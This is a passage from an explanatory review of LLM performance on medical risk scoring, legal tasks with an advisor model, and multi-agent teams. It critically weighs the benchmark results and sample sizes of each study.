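The specialists' rules helped models of every size tested, so even the largest applied these scores to hospital notes less well without them. With the rules in the prompt, models several times larger than 80B had no advantage. That makes sense because the patient's facts are in the record and the criteria are in the prompt. But 50 cases are few for ranking six models, especially since the team also used them to revise the prompt. The fact that every model benefited also doesn't show whether small or large models gained more.

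Even with the rules, Qwen3-Next sometimes inferred long bed rest from notes about a bandaged limb, and it counted a tracheostomy (an opening made in the windpipe) as major surgery. It made 128 errors on the Caprini items, about two for every three patients. Most didn't change a patient's risk category, and the model chose the right category 86% of the time. However, it recognised only 22% of the low-risk patients and put the others in higher categories. Ma and colleagues recommend it for flagging high-risk patients, but not for ruling out risk.

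The effects of other kinds of prompt do depend on model size. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) tested Gemma 3 and its medically trained version, MedGemma, on multiple-choice questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped at 27B, but it had mixed effects at 1B and 4B and in some cases lowered accuracy by 6.9%. Small models may not reason well enough to benefit from this prompt.

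Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also made models reason for a minimum length. When the prompt had no reference text, the extra reasoning alone raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy from 58.1% to 80.1%. When the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer, reasoning beyond about 128 to 256 tokens lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. An agent that has already found the right document may therefore do better to answer promptly.

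### Consulting a stronger model

Fireworks AI tested a workflow in which GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, did 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice. GLM chose when to call Opus, usually while checking its work and sometimes while drafting. It made an average of 0.83 calls per task.

| Setup | Tasks passed, of 100 | Cost of all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
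| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as advisor | 18 | $368 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |

The result is good evidence that the pair costs much less than Opus alone, but not that it does better legal work. Two equally good systems would differ by at least four tasks about 44% of the time, and by at least six about 23% of the time.

Any improvement over GLM alone is also due at least partly to the advice it received. GLM took more steps after receiving advice, so extra computation may have helped too. A fairer comparison would have let GLM review its own drafts for the same number of extra steps. GLM 5.1 is far larger than 100B parameters, and a smaller model might be worse at recognising when it needs help.

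The workflow has a more basic drawback for a law firm that wants to keep client documents in-house, because any question to the advisor may contain confidential material. The firm can't know in advance which tasks will lead to a question. It could use a larger open-weight model on its own servers as the advisor, but it would need the hardware to run it.

### Teams of agents

A team can also consist of several copies of one model, in which case any gain comes from organisation and computation. In *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), a planning model divides a task into parts and assigns each to an agent, along with the conditions for accepting the result. Another agent, usually the first one's supervisor, reviews the result before other agents can use it. In the expense audit, for example, the agent that applies the spending limit couldn't start until a supervisor had accepted the list of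 alcoholic drinks.

The researchers ran AutoSwarm once on the 80 investment banking tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1, using GPT-5.6 Luna. It passed 41.25% of them, while Mercor's official score for the same model is 35.3%. If AutoSwarm were no better than the single model, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The official score also comes from a different harness, so the difference may not be due to teamwork.

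A better-controlled test used 117 crafting problems in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, again with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Setup | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7% |
| Several agents working independently | 70.1% |
| Agents that discuss and vote | 39.3% |
| One coordinator with three agents | 48.7% |
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| AutoSwarm without supervisors' review | 61.5% |

AutoSwarm's lead over one agent is probably real, but independent agents achieved about two-thirds of that gain without exchanging messages, so much of the benefit may have come from extra attempts. AutoSwarm solved only five more problems than the independent agents, which could easily be luck. The agents that discussed and voted solved far fewer problems than one agent alone, so poor organisation was worse than using a single agent.

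*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of small models could replace a larger one. A Qwen3-8B planner gave work to three other 8B agents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The comparison below is between this team and single agents that had direct access to tools. In every setup, the planner or single agent could reason before acting.

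| Test | One 8B agent | Team of 8B agents | One 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team matched the 32B agent on GAIA, but a single 8B agent did almost as well, so teamwork added little there. The team beat the single 8B agent by much more in mathematics and science. Its ten-point lead over the 32B agent in mathematics could be due to chance because, judging by the scores, the test had only about 60 questions.

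Most of the agent team's improvement on GAIA came from letting the planner reason before it assigned work, which raised the score from 12.7% to 23.0%. Letting only the other agents reason raised it to 15.8%. When the planner reasoned, replacing the other agents with 1.7B models did not change the score, and replacing them with 32B models raised it by less than one percentage point. This suggests that a company building such a team should use its best model for planning.

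This gain required no stronger model and little extra computation. Letting the planner reason added only about 0.6 seconds per question, because better plans needed fewer tool calls. The team also used 43% fewer tokens than a single 8B agent with reasoning, since its planner read a short summary of progress at each step instead of the full history. But both the team and the 32B agent failed more than three-quarters of the GAIA tasks, so matching the 32B agent is weak evidence that a team of small models could do long professional work.
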